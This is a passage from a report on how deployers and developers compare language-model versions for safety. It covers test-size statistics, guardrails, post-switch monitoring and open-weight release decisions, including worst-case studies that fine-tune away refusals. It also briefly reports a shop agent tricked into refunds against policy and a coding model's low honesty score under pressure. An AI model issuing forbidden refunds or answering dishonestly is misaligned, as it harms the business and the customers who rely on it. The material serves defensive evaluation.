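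If there are failures, the same logic gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the failure rate at which you would see this few failures or fewer only 5% of the time. Two failures in 300 give a bound of about 2.1%. The observed rate is 0.67%, but the version hasn't met a 1% tolerance, because a true rate of 2% could have produced the same result.

The table shows how many tests a version needs to meet a tolerance, depending on how often it fails.

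| Tolerance | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of this size are good for finding common faults, but a clean result on 50 prompts only rules out failure rates above about 6%, and one on 200 rules out rates above 1.5%. So passing a hard gate doesn't show that failures are impossible, or even very rare.

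Running only the minimum number of tests needed to check a tolerance, with no failures allowed, will reject many good models. A version with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, would fail at least once in 300 tests about 78% of the time, and a version with a rate of 0.1% would do so about 26% of the time. With 628 tests and two failures allowed, the version with the 0.1% rate would pass about 97% of the time. Running more than the minimum is worthwhile if the deployer doesn't want to turn down good upgrades.

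Testing in stages can save money. *CORE-RL* (2026), which studies control programs trained by trial and error in simulation, suggests adding tests only while a pass still looks possible. The deployer should set the stages in advance and use a statistical bound that accounts for checking the results at each one. If it keeps adding prompts until the results look good, a bad version gets several chances to pass.

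All these bounds apply only to prompts like the ones in the test, and repeats of a prompt don't count towards the total. Repeats are still useful for finding unstable answers. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small Gemma model failed about 5.5% of the time even at temperature 0. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* cites a finding on open-weight models that running each item once missed 42% of the items whose results had reliably changed. For small budgets, IMDA suggests running the full set once and repeating only the prompts with borderline answers.

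Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that public benchmarks of a few hundred prompts can support claims about harms that occur around 1% of the time, but are far too small for rare and catastrophic ones. Even a test of 100,000 prompts that finds no instance of a harm is only weak evidence that the harm occurs less than once in 100,000 prompts.

Kaur argues that a skilled attacker can provide much stronger evidence. If an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign would provide about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a harm that occurs once in 1,000. The percentages are invented, and a deployer rarely knows the real ones. But the argument supports spending part of the budget on a good red teamer instead of more fixed prompts, especially for the worst harm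 on the list.

### Running both versions with and without guardrails

The deployer gives both versions the same items, grades their answers the same way, and keeps every answer so that it can compare them in pairs. People should check a sample of the grades. At Verint, three assessors graded 55 answers from the company's own test set and found that the best automatic grader accepted about 38% of the wrong answers. Casey and colleagues corrected their comparison for these errors.

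The deployer runs everything once without guardrails and once with them. This includes the harmless requests, because filters block some of those too. The deployer should choose between the versions based on the results with guardrails, since that is the setup customers will get. The results without guardrails show what would happen if the filter failed.

If the deployer adjusts a filter during testing, it needs new prompts to test the adjusted version. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) covers filters made of a language model following written instructions. It uses one set of examples to write candidate instructions, another to choose between them and calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound on missed attacks, and a third for the final test. A small deployer can manage with two sets, as long as the set used for the final score played no part in designing the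 filter.

### Writing the decision rule

The deployer has four options, and its rule should set out in advance which results lead to each.

A deployer can adopt the new version if it stays within every tolerance and is not clearly worse than the old one on any harm that matters. Switching brings the improvements at once and ends exposure to the old version's faults.

If a guardrail outside the model can stop the candidate's failures, the deployer can adopt the candidate and add the guardrail. This works particularly well for tool misuse, because a permission check doesn't have to interpret language. The guardrail will need maintenance and will sometimes interfere with legitimate requests.

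Waiting makes sense when something the decision depends on is already expected, such as an outside evaluation, a corrected checkpoint or a fix to the serving software. The deployer should set a date for deciding again, since there will always be another version to wait for.

The case for staying with the current version is strongest when the candidate is worse on a serious harm that no available guardrail can stop. Staying is also reasonable when the gain is too small to justify the work of switching.

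A deployer should decide before testing whether a doubtful result counts for or against a candidate model. Casey and colleagues planned to eliminate any model with "a measurable decrease in correctness", but they eliminated Gemma 3 27B because they couldn't be confident that it was an improvement. Its estimated change on Verint's own questions was a gain of 0.6 points, with a 90% interval from −4.8 to 6.0. That isn't a measurable decrease, so Gemma should have survived under the written rule. Requiring proof of improvement may well be the better policy for a company with better candidates available.

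### The furniture shop's decision

The shop will adopt the candidate if tests show that it meets all four limits. If the candidate misses one, the shop will adopt it only after confirming that its own staff can build and test a guardrail within two weeks. Otherwise, the shop will wait if someone else has promised a fix, and keep its current version if not.

Without the filter, the current version answers 54 of 300 harmful requests and the candidate answers 39. These are the results with the filter on, from 300 items in each test:

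| Test | Limit | Current version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | Upper bound of 5% | 12 (bound 6.4%) | 8 (bound 4.8%) |
| Refunds against policy | Upper bound of 1% | 0 (bound 1.0%) | 5 (bound 3.5%) |
| Other customers' data revealed | No failures | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused | At most 5 points worse than now | 9 | 15 |

The candidate passes the tests on harmful requests, customer data and harmless requests. It refuses nine harmless requests that the current version answers and answers three that the current version refuses, so the paired interval extends to 4.3 points worse than the current version, just inside the limit.

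The candidate fails on refunds. Its five failures against none for the other version could be luck, since the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.06. But the shop set a limit of 1%, and the results don't show that the candidate can stay below it.

The shop reads the five conversations. In each, the customer claimed that an employee had already promised the refund, and the model treated the claim as true. The shop therefore changes its payment system to reject any refund the order record doesn't support and send the case to an employee.

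The shop based this fix on the five failures, so it tests the fix on 300 new conversations. The candidate tries to issue six forbidden refunds, and the payment system blocks all of them. In a separate test, the payment system also holds up four legitimate refunds, which an employee can approve in a few minutes. The candidate now meets the limit, so the shop adopts it with the added guardrail.

The current version also fails, on harmful requests, so the shop could instead have kept it and improved its filter. That would make sense if a better filter were ready to install. But a filter has to recognise harmful requests in any wording, whereas the payment check is a few lines of code that the shop can inspect.

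A model that accepts customers' refund claims too easily might also accept a caller's request to change someone else's delivery address. The shop should test for this before it gives the agent more tools.

### The cost of staying

Staying with the current version has risks too, though it can look like the cautious choice. That version keeps its known weaknesses, and attackers can go on searching for new ones in their own copies of the weights. If the shop had tested only the candidate, it would not have learned that the version its customers were already using broke one of the shop's limits.

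Support for older models also ends. Casey and colleagues report that the proprietary models in Verint's products reach end of life about every 12 months. *AI Assurance* puts the usual period at 12 to 18 months after general release. Downloaded weights don't expire, so their users have more time, but a host can stop serving a model, as DeepSeek did with V4 Flash. Even a deployer with its own servers will probably find fewer new evaluations of an old checkpoint and less help with the software that runs it.

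Switching models gets faster with practice. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a set procedure and a collection of tests. A deployer that keeps its current model for now can still build its test set, so that it is ready when it has to move.

### After the switch

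Tests before the switch can't cover everything customers will do, so the deployer has to keep monitoring the model afterwards. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that best practice for monitoring is still immature and that experts haven't settled how often to do it. A sensible schedule depends on how quickly harm would build up before anyone noticed.

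A deployer that runs the model on its own servers should record checksums for the weights, tokenizer, chat template, system prompt and filter settings, and compare them at every restart. A deployer that uses a hosting provider has to test the model's answers instead.

The deployer can do that with little compute by running a small set of refusal prompts every day, such as 30 harmful requests that the model refused in every trial run. The alarm should allow for chance, because if each prompt has a 1% chance of getting an answer on any given day, the model will answer at least one about one day in four. An alarm that goes off at three or more answers in a day would give a false warning about once a year. It would still catch a copy with its refusals removed, like the one at Prime Intellect, on the first daily run that reached it.

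A smaller change, such as a switch to lower precision, might not set off this alarm, so the deployer should rerun a larger set from time to time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends keeping a fixed collection of important cases and past failures, and running it whenever the model, prompts or underlying documents change.

Staff and customers also need an obvious place to report incidents. Each report should record the time, the full conversation and the checkpoint in use. Confirmed incidents then become new test prompts. A shop employee who notices an odd refund may be the first to discover a trick that the tests didn't cover.

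Some incidents will justify going back to the old version. The deployer should keep that version's weights, prompt, template, settings and filters together, because nobody has tested the old model with the new prompt. Before switching, a deployer that uses a hosting provider should download the old weights or get the provider to promise to keep serving them.

The deployer should rehearse the return to the old version by switching a test system back, timing the switch and running the refusal prompts to check that the old version works as before. It should also name the person who can order the return and the events that trigger it, such as one confirmed leak of customer data. Going back also restores the old version's weaknesses. If the furniture shop returned to its earlier model, it would again exceed its limit for harmful requests, so it might do better to turn off the refund tool and leave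 the new model running.

### What a small firm can do in a day

A firm with one technical employee can still learn a lot in a day. The employee can confirm which checkpoint the firm is getting, then write 50 harmful requests, 50 harmless requests that resemble them, and 50 tasks that use the agent's tools. Running both versions on these prompts produces 300 answers, which take five hours to read at one a minute. This should reveal any common fault, and the employee will understand the model's behaviour better than someone who has only seen a score.

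Free software can do part of the testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions two tools, Inspect and Moonshot, that come with many public benchmarks built in. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, a Moonshot user picks a test, chooses the number of prompts and gets a grade from A to E. The firm should also download the detailed results, because a good grade can hide one serious failure.

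The guide's example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, which means sending the model's answers to OpenAI. A firm that chose an open-weight model to keep its data private should run such tests only on invented data, or use a judge on its own machines.

The firm has to trust other people's results for what it can't test itself. Fifty prompts without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 5%, let alone show that the rate is below one in 1,000 conversations. An employee without special training won't match a skilled attacker, and a day of testing is too short to see how an agent behaves over long tasks. The firm still has to rely on evaluators such as CAISI to assess the risk of biological or cyber attacks.

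## Deciding whether to release weights

A developer can't undo the publication of weights the way a deployer can roll back an upgrade, because people keep, modify and re-upload their copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that this makes every precaution before release more important, and that the question has become more urgent as open-weight models have come closer to the best closed ones.

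Developers rarely know how likely a model is to help someone cause a disaster, but they can find out much more easily whether it is more capable than the models people already have. Many release decisions therefore depend on that comparison. The documents that justify these decisions are among the safety comparisons deployers later read.

### The marginal risk test

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people can already do:

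marginal risk = risk with the new model available − risk without it

If a developer withholds a new model, people can still use thousands of other open-weight models, closed models available to anyone through a service, search engines and textbooks. The marginal risk of releasing a dangerous model can therefore be close to zero, if an attacker who couldn't get it would download another that works as well.

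Nobody can measure either of these risks directly, so developers run capability tests on the new model and its rivals and use the difference in scores as a stand-in. Suppose the best available model scores 45% on a hacking test. By this measure, a new model that scores 40% adds nothing, and one that scores 60% adds 15 points.

Test scores don't measure how many people can run a model. A model that runs on a laptop is available to more people than an equally capable one that needs a rack of servers, so it may add risk even if its score is no higher. Attackers also can't use a closed model as freely as downloaded weights, so a developer that treats the two as equally available when comparing them will make its own release look safer than it is.

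### gpt-oss at its worst

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the study that contributed to the decision. Earlier developers had estimated the harm from an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. An attacker with the weights can train the refusals away, so OpenAI tried to find out what gpt-oss-120b could do after such training.

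On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. But the version OpenAI had fine-tuned to imitate an attacker scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to refuse almost nothing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

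They then made comparisons with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what people could already download, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, to check absolute risk. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. Against the open-weight models, the results varied by test:

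- On practical laboratory knowledge, it was about level with Kimi K2.
- At finding errors in laboratory protocols, it was slightly better than DeepSeek R1.
- On the questions about creating threats, its scores were too close to those of the three rivals to separate them.
- On a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work, it was clearly better than all three, and so was the unmodified gpt-oss.

On four further tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned versions scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

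In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored no higher than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which training on hacking challenges did not fix.

OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier, and it accepted that small marginal risk. The study gives no figure for how large an increase would have been too much, so another developer could cite it as a precedent for a somewhat larger increase.

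Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the rivals and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. This makes the case for release stronger. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, which makes the absolute risk harder to judge.

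### Reusing the finding for later models

In October 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two more models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to sort content according to a written policy, such as a forum's rules on harassment. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), OpenAI relied on the earlier worst-case study because it had trained the new models without adding any biology or cybersecurity data, and so judged that the study's finding still applied.

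This argument is reasonable for these models. An attacker who wanted their underlying capabilities could already download gpt-oss, and the original study had tested what further training could do to it. OpenAI did test how the new models behave as chatbots, using gpt-oss as the baseline, because people might use them that way despite its advice and the earlier refusal scores might not still hold after fine-tuning.

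The same argument would be much weaker for an ordinary successor. For example, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, but a finding about GLM-5.2 would be weak evidence about GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

### Code World Model and the weaker-than-others argument

Meta released Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, in September 2025. Song, Ney and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, based the case for release mainly on a comparison with three open-weight models. These are some of the scores:

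| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity knowledge | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Hacking challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Practice machines fully broken into, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Software exploits completed, of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| Errors found in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

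Code World Model beat some of its three rivals on some tests, but it did not beat all three on any test. This satisfies the marginal risk test, because an attacker could already download a model at least as good. Meta also placed the model within the "moderate" risk level of its own safety framework.

Meta did not fine-tune Code World Model as an attacker might. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* justifies this by assuming that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models. That is a poor assumption for an open-weight model, because one expert can modify the weights and upload the result for everyone else. The omission weakens the comparison with rival models less than it might seem, since the same expert could modify those too. But nobody checked whether Code World Model would gain more from such training than its rivals.

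Refusals also affected the baseline. On some hacking challenges, gpt-oss-120b, the strongest rival, gave general advice instead of carrying out the steps, which may have lowered its score. If so, it was more capable than it looked, and Meta's case for release was better than its figures suggest.

In the model card, Meta tells deployers that Code World Model does not significantly increase the risk of enabling threat scenarios compared with existing open-source models. That claim is limited to those scenarios, though a deployer could mistake it for a general assurance of safety. Meta also tested models under pressure to contradict what they know. Code World Model's honesty score was 44.8% when the grader saw only its final answers, compared with 87.3% for gpt-oss-120b. For a firm that wants an assistant to report honestly on whether its code works, that result matters more than the release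 decision.

### Inkling and a broader version of the test

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, also compared its Inkling models with existing open-weight models before releasing them. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company says that finding a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". It therefore also considered whether Inkling's image and audio input and ease of customisation might make existing capabilities easier to use.

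The company ran its own tests, including one in 17 languages that paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, and a worst-case fine-tuning study. It also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for assistance with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for loss-of-control behaviour such as sabotage.

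Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. Its assessment is broader than Meta's and includes more outside testing than a simple comparison of capability scores. But whether a risk is "material" is a matter of judgment, and Thinking Machines made that judgment about a model it wanted to release.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek made this kind of comparison a standing policy. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risks, which includes rules for releasing weights.

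DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that each needs its own approval, so DeepSeek could offer a model as a hosted service without publishing the weights.

According to Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), a Chinese technology report, DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk enough. DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier in each of its policy's four risk areas, which range from cyberattacks to loss of control.

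| Tier | The model's level in that area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | No release unless red-line analysis shows a recorded safety margin |

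A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable, regardless of what other developers have released. The company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI also assessed a DeepSeek model for a fee, and this dual role is a reason to involve other evaluators as well.

Rating each area separately prevents good results in one from hiding danger in another. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model's overall benchmark ranking does not decide its tier. A model could be mediocre at most tasks and still be the best open-weight model at writing exploits.

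At L2, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that keep working after release and consider releasing the weights in stages. Zhidongxi lists testing without guardrails as an L2 condition, but TechNode reports that all candidates for open-weight release must undergo it. Yicai's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (2026) matches TechNode's account, so the stricter version is probably correct.

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open-weight models in every risk area, so it would probably have been rated L1 in all of them. A deployer that saw only "L1" on a model card would know how the model's dangerous capabilities compared with those of rival models, but not how easily customers could get past its refusals.

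The promised model cards would give deployers more information than the tier alone. DeepSeek committed to using each card to confirm that it had assessed the model, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including outside evaluations) and give the reasons for release. This goes beyond the documentation that EU law requires for downstream firms.

Outsiders would still have to take much of DeepSeek's safety assessment on trust. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and teams, and outside experts join when needed. The teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases, but they all work for DeepSeek, which benefits from a release.

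### The policy's disappearance from DeepSeek's site

On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published the policy, the Chinese news site Guancha noticed that it was gone from the company's website. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) shows the transparency page on both days and describes the policy using copies that social media users had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal.

Guancha's screenshots are good evidence that DeepSeek took the document down, but not that it abandoned the policy. The company might be correcting a mistake or rewriting a misunderstood passage, since some developers had taken the document as a sign that DeepSeek would stop releasing weights. ChinaTechNews described the policy a day later without mentioning the removal.

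Until DeepSeek republishes the document or explains what happened, deployers should treat it as a statement of what the company intended on 3 December. If the next DeepSeek model card names the risk areas and gives reasons for the release, the company is probably still following at least that part of the policy.

### Why compare at all?

One argument for the marginal risk test is that if an equally dangerous model is already public, holding back a new one takes almost nothing away from attackers. It also denies everyone else, including people who defend computer systems, the new model's benefits.

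Comparison also lets developers avoid deciding what score is safe, which nobody can do well. No test can establish that a score of, say, 70% in biology is safe and 71% is not. Developers can much more easily find out whether a new model scores higher than the models already in circulation. If they run the same test on both models under the same conditions, some of the test's faults will affect both scores equally and matter less to the difference.

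A developer of a modest model might also reasonably object that it is unfair to face a stricter standard than the makers of more dangerous models that are already public. But if those earlier releases were mistakes, applying the same standard again would not help the public much.

### How small additions raise the baseline

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b only seven weeks before Meta released Code World Model, and gpt-oss-120b scored highest on the test of laboratory protocols in Meta's comparison. Without it, Code World Model would have scored highest, although its lead over Llama 4 Maverick was within the margin of error. In July, before gpt-oss-120b was released, it would have been a little harder for Meta to claim that Code World Model was no stronger than what people already had.

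Small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Suppose developers consider a three-point increase on a hacking test too small to matter. Ten releases, each three points better than the last, would raise the best available score by 30 points, even though no developer made an increase it thought mattered. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in the gpt-oss study and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

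A stricter rule would prevent this kind of drift by barring the release of any model that scored higher than the best one available. But a developer that ignored the rule could still raise the best available score for everybody else, and the rule would also block models whose benefits outweighed a small added risk.

DeepSeek's policy addresses part of the problem. The company says it will record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, and L2 and L3 models face red lines that do not depend on what competitors release. L1 is the weak point because if another developer released a model that crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1 and avoid the red-line analysis. DeepSeek could still refuse to release it after the usual assessment, but the tiers would not require a closer one.

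Defenders of the test can reply that a developer does not make the world safer by withholding a model that adds nothing to what is already available. This is a good reply for a developer behind the frontier, because stronger models remain available whatever it does, but not for one at the frontier, whose release would raise the baseline. A developer at the frontier needs an absolute limit, and probably also a fixed reference, such as the best open-weight model from a year earlier. Comparing a new model with both old and current rivals would show gradual increases in risk.

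### When a weak test favours release

A test that can't tell two models apart normally doesn't show whether one is more dangerous. But a developer deciding whether to release weights hopes to show that its model is no more dangerous than the rest, so finding no difference can look like good news. An insensitive test therefore makes release easier to justify, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

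None of the four models in Meta's comparison fully broke into any of the ten practice machines. By the method deployers can use for tests without failures, zero successes out of ten is consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, so two models could differ considerably and both score zero. Meta reduced this problem by also counting the intermediate steps each model completed, which averaged between 41% and 54% depending on the model.

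The results on the 40 hacking challenges are also imprecise. Code World Model solved ten and gpt-oss-120b solved 11, a difference of 2.5 percentage points that favours Meta's model on safety. In a simple unpaired calculation, the 95% interval runs from 22 points lower to 17 points higher for Code World Model's solve rate. Pairing the results by challenge would probably narrow the interval, but the totals alone can't rule out that Meta's model was substantially more capable.

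A test that is too easy can also hide differences between models. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the best open and closed models all scored within five points of the estimated level of human experts, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

The remedy is for the developer to set, before testing, the largest increase in dangerous capability it would accept, and to release the weights only if the upper end of the interval for the difference is below that limit. With a limit of five points, the hacking challenges alone would not have justified releasing Code World Model. Meta would have needed more challenges or stronger evidence from other tests.

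A comparison is fairer when the developer puts the same effort into getting the best out of every model. Weak prompts or poor tools would make the new model look less capable than it is, while refusals by rival models would lower the baseline it is compared against. Meta used each developer's recommended settings and checked that the rivals performed normally on common benchmarks. Fine-tuning every model as an attacker might would be a better test, but OpenAI found it too expensive to do for every rival.

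### The EU rule on similarly safe models

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also uses comparisons, but for a narrower purpose. Its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, lets a developer argue that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model and so avoid some requirements, notably evaluation by independent outsiders.

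The reference has to be a model whose risks the developer has good grounds to consider acceptable, and about which it knows enough to make the comparison. The new model then has to meet three main conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than those of the reference model, apart from a negligible margin.
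- No known difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk.

Under the Code, it doesn't matter whether someone else has already released something worse. This makes its baseline better than that of a pure marginal risk test, because a careless competitor can't raise it. Developers often know their own previous models best, so the rule also encourages them to compare a new model with its predecessor, which is the comparison deployers need.

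The third condition is especially important for open weights. Suppose a developer has offered a model only through a filtered service and now wants to publish the weights of a similar successor. Equal benchmark scores should not be enough to justify publication, because the two releases differ in safeguards even if the models are equally capable.

Lightweight benchmarks are quick to run but may miss a new ability. The rule could also let negligible increases add up if each model became the reference for the next. "Similarly safe" is a judgment about systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, so a bank's chatbot could still be less reliable after an upgrade to a model that meets the standard.

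### What developers do when results are worrying

Developers have options between releasing a model and abandoning it. 凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek's policy allows it to pause a release, use another version of the model or remove a dangerous capability.

A delay gives the developer time to run more tests and lets defenders prepare. Two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3, may be enough to fix some software flaws that the model finds, but it is short for organisations that take months to update their systems. Waiting can also lower a model's marginal risk without making the model any safer. If competitors release stronger models in the meantime, a model that failed a marginal-risk test in June could pass it in December.

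Thinking Machines suggests staged release, in which the developer expands access only as the evidence supports it. Options include monitored API access, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers and early access for vetted defenders. These let the developer observe how people use the model and withdraw access if necessary. Publishing the weights comes last because it is the only step the developer can't reverse.

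Seeing little misuse of a model on a hosted service is limited evidence that its weights are safe to release. Attackers might hold back while the developer can monitor them, and the service's filters could block attempts that would succeed with the raw weights. The developer should therefore use the hosted stage to learn what people try to do, and rely on tests without guardrails to find out how far the model would help them.

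Thinking Machines acknowledges that releasing a model in stages also involves a trade-off. Defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but wider access gives more people the chance to misuse them. If the stages move too slowly, lessons from an old model may no longer apply by the time defenders have learned them.

The developer can also keep the model hosted indefinitely. This keeps guardrails and account controls in place, but deployers that need to run the model themselves would have to stay with an older one or move to another developer. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek's policy could have this effect.

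### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could build protection into the weights. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but an attacker would have to teach it the material that was filtered out. Filtering may also deprive defenders of useful knowledge, since much of the material that helps people attack systems also helps them find flaws.

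The evidence that filtering training data makes a model less capable in hazardous biology is mixed. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology material and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. After both models had extra training to stop them refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had no clear effect.

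Filtering may still work, since removing half of a subject is very different from removing nearly all of it. Wallace and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which found that more thorough filtering can produce safeguards that resist tampering. Thinking Machines still treats separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence as an open research question.

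Hacking is probably one of the harder abilities to remove from a model, because it draws on programming, reasoning and the patient use of tools, which customers also want from a coding model. A developer can leave descriptions of attacks out of the training data, but a model that programs well can work out some of them from scratch. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have nevertheless announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models.

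### What Moonshot's "cut" means

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

A deployer that runs the predecessor could easily read "cut" as meaning that the new model is less capable of hacking than the one it has now. In fact, the 90.5% presumably belongs to a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the material, which Moonshot did not release. The two possible baselines lead to opposite conclusions:

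| Baseline | Score | Change to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the removal | 90.5% | Down 9.5 points |
| The predecessor | 33% | Up 48 points |

The fall of 9.5 points is an estimate of how well the removal worked, while the rise of 48 points is the change for someone moving from the predecessor to K3.1 Pro. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which could slow down some attackers. Without it, the rise would have been 57.5 points, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase.

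The right baseline for marginal risk is the strongest open-weight model available when Moonshot published the weights, whoever made it, rather than either of these two. K3.1 Pro would have added very little if a rival had already scored 80% on the same test, but a lot, even after the cut, if the best rival had scored 40%.

The result also doesn't show how much of the missing ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning. To measure this, Moonshot would need to fine-tune the released model as an attacker might and repeat the test. If the score returned to 90%, the removal would have done little to reduce the worst-case risk.

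A higher hacking score doesn't necessarily give a deployer reason to reject the upgrade. A security team may want the added hacking ability, and a firm that uses the model to translate documents may never notice it. But a firm that gives the model access to its servers should plan for an agent much better at breaking into systems than the one it replaces.
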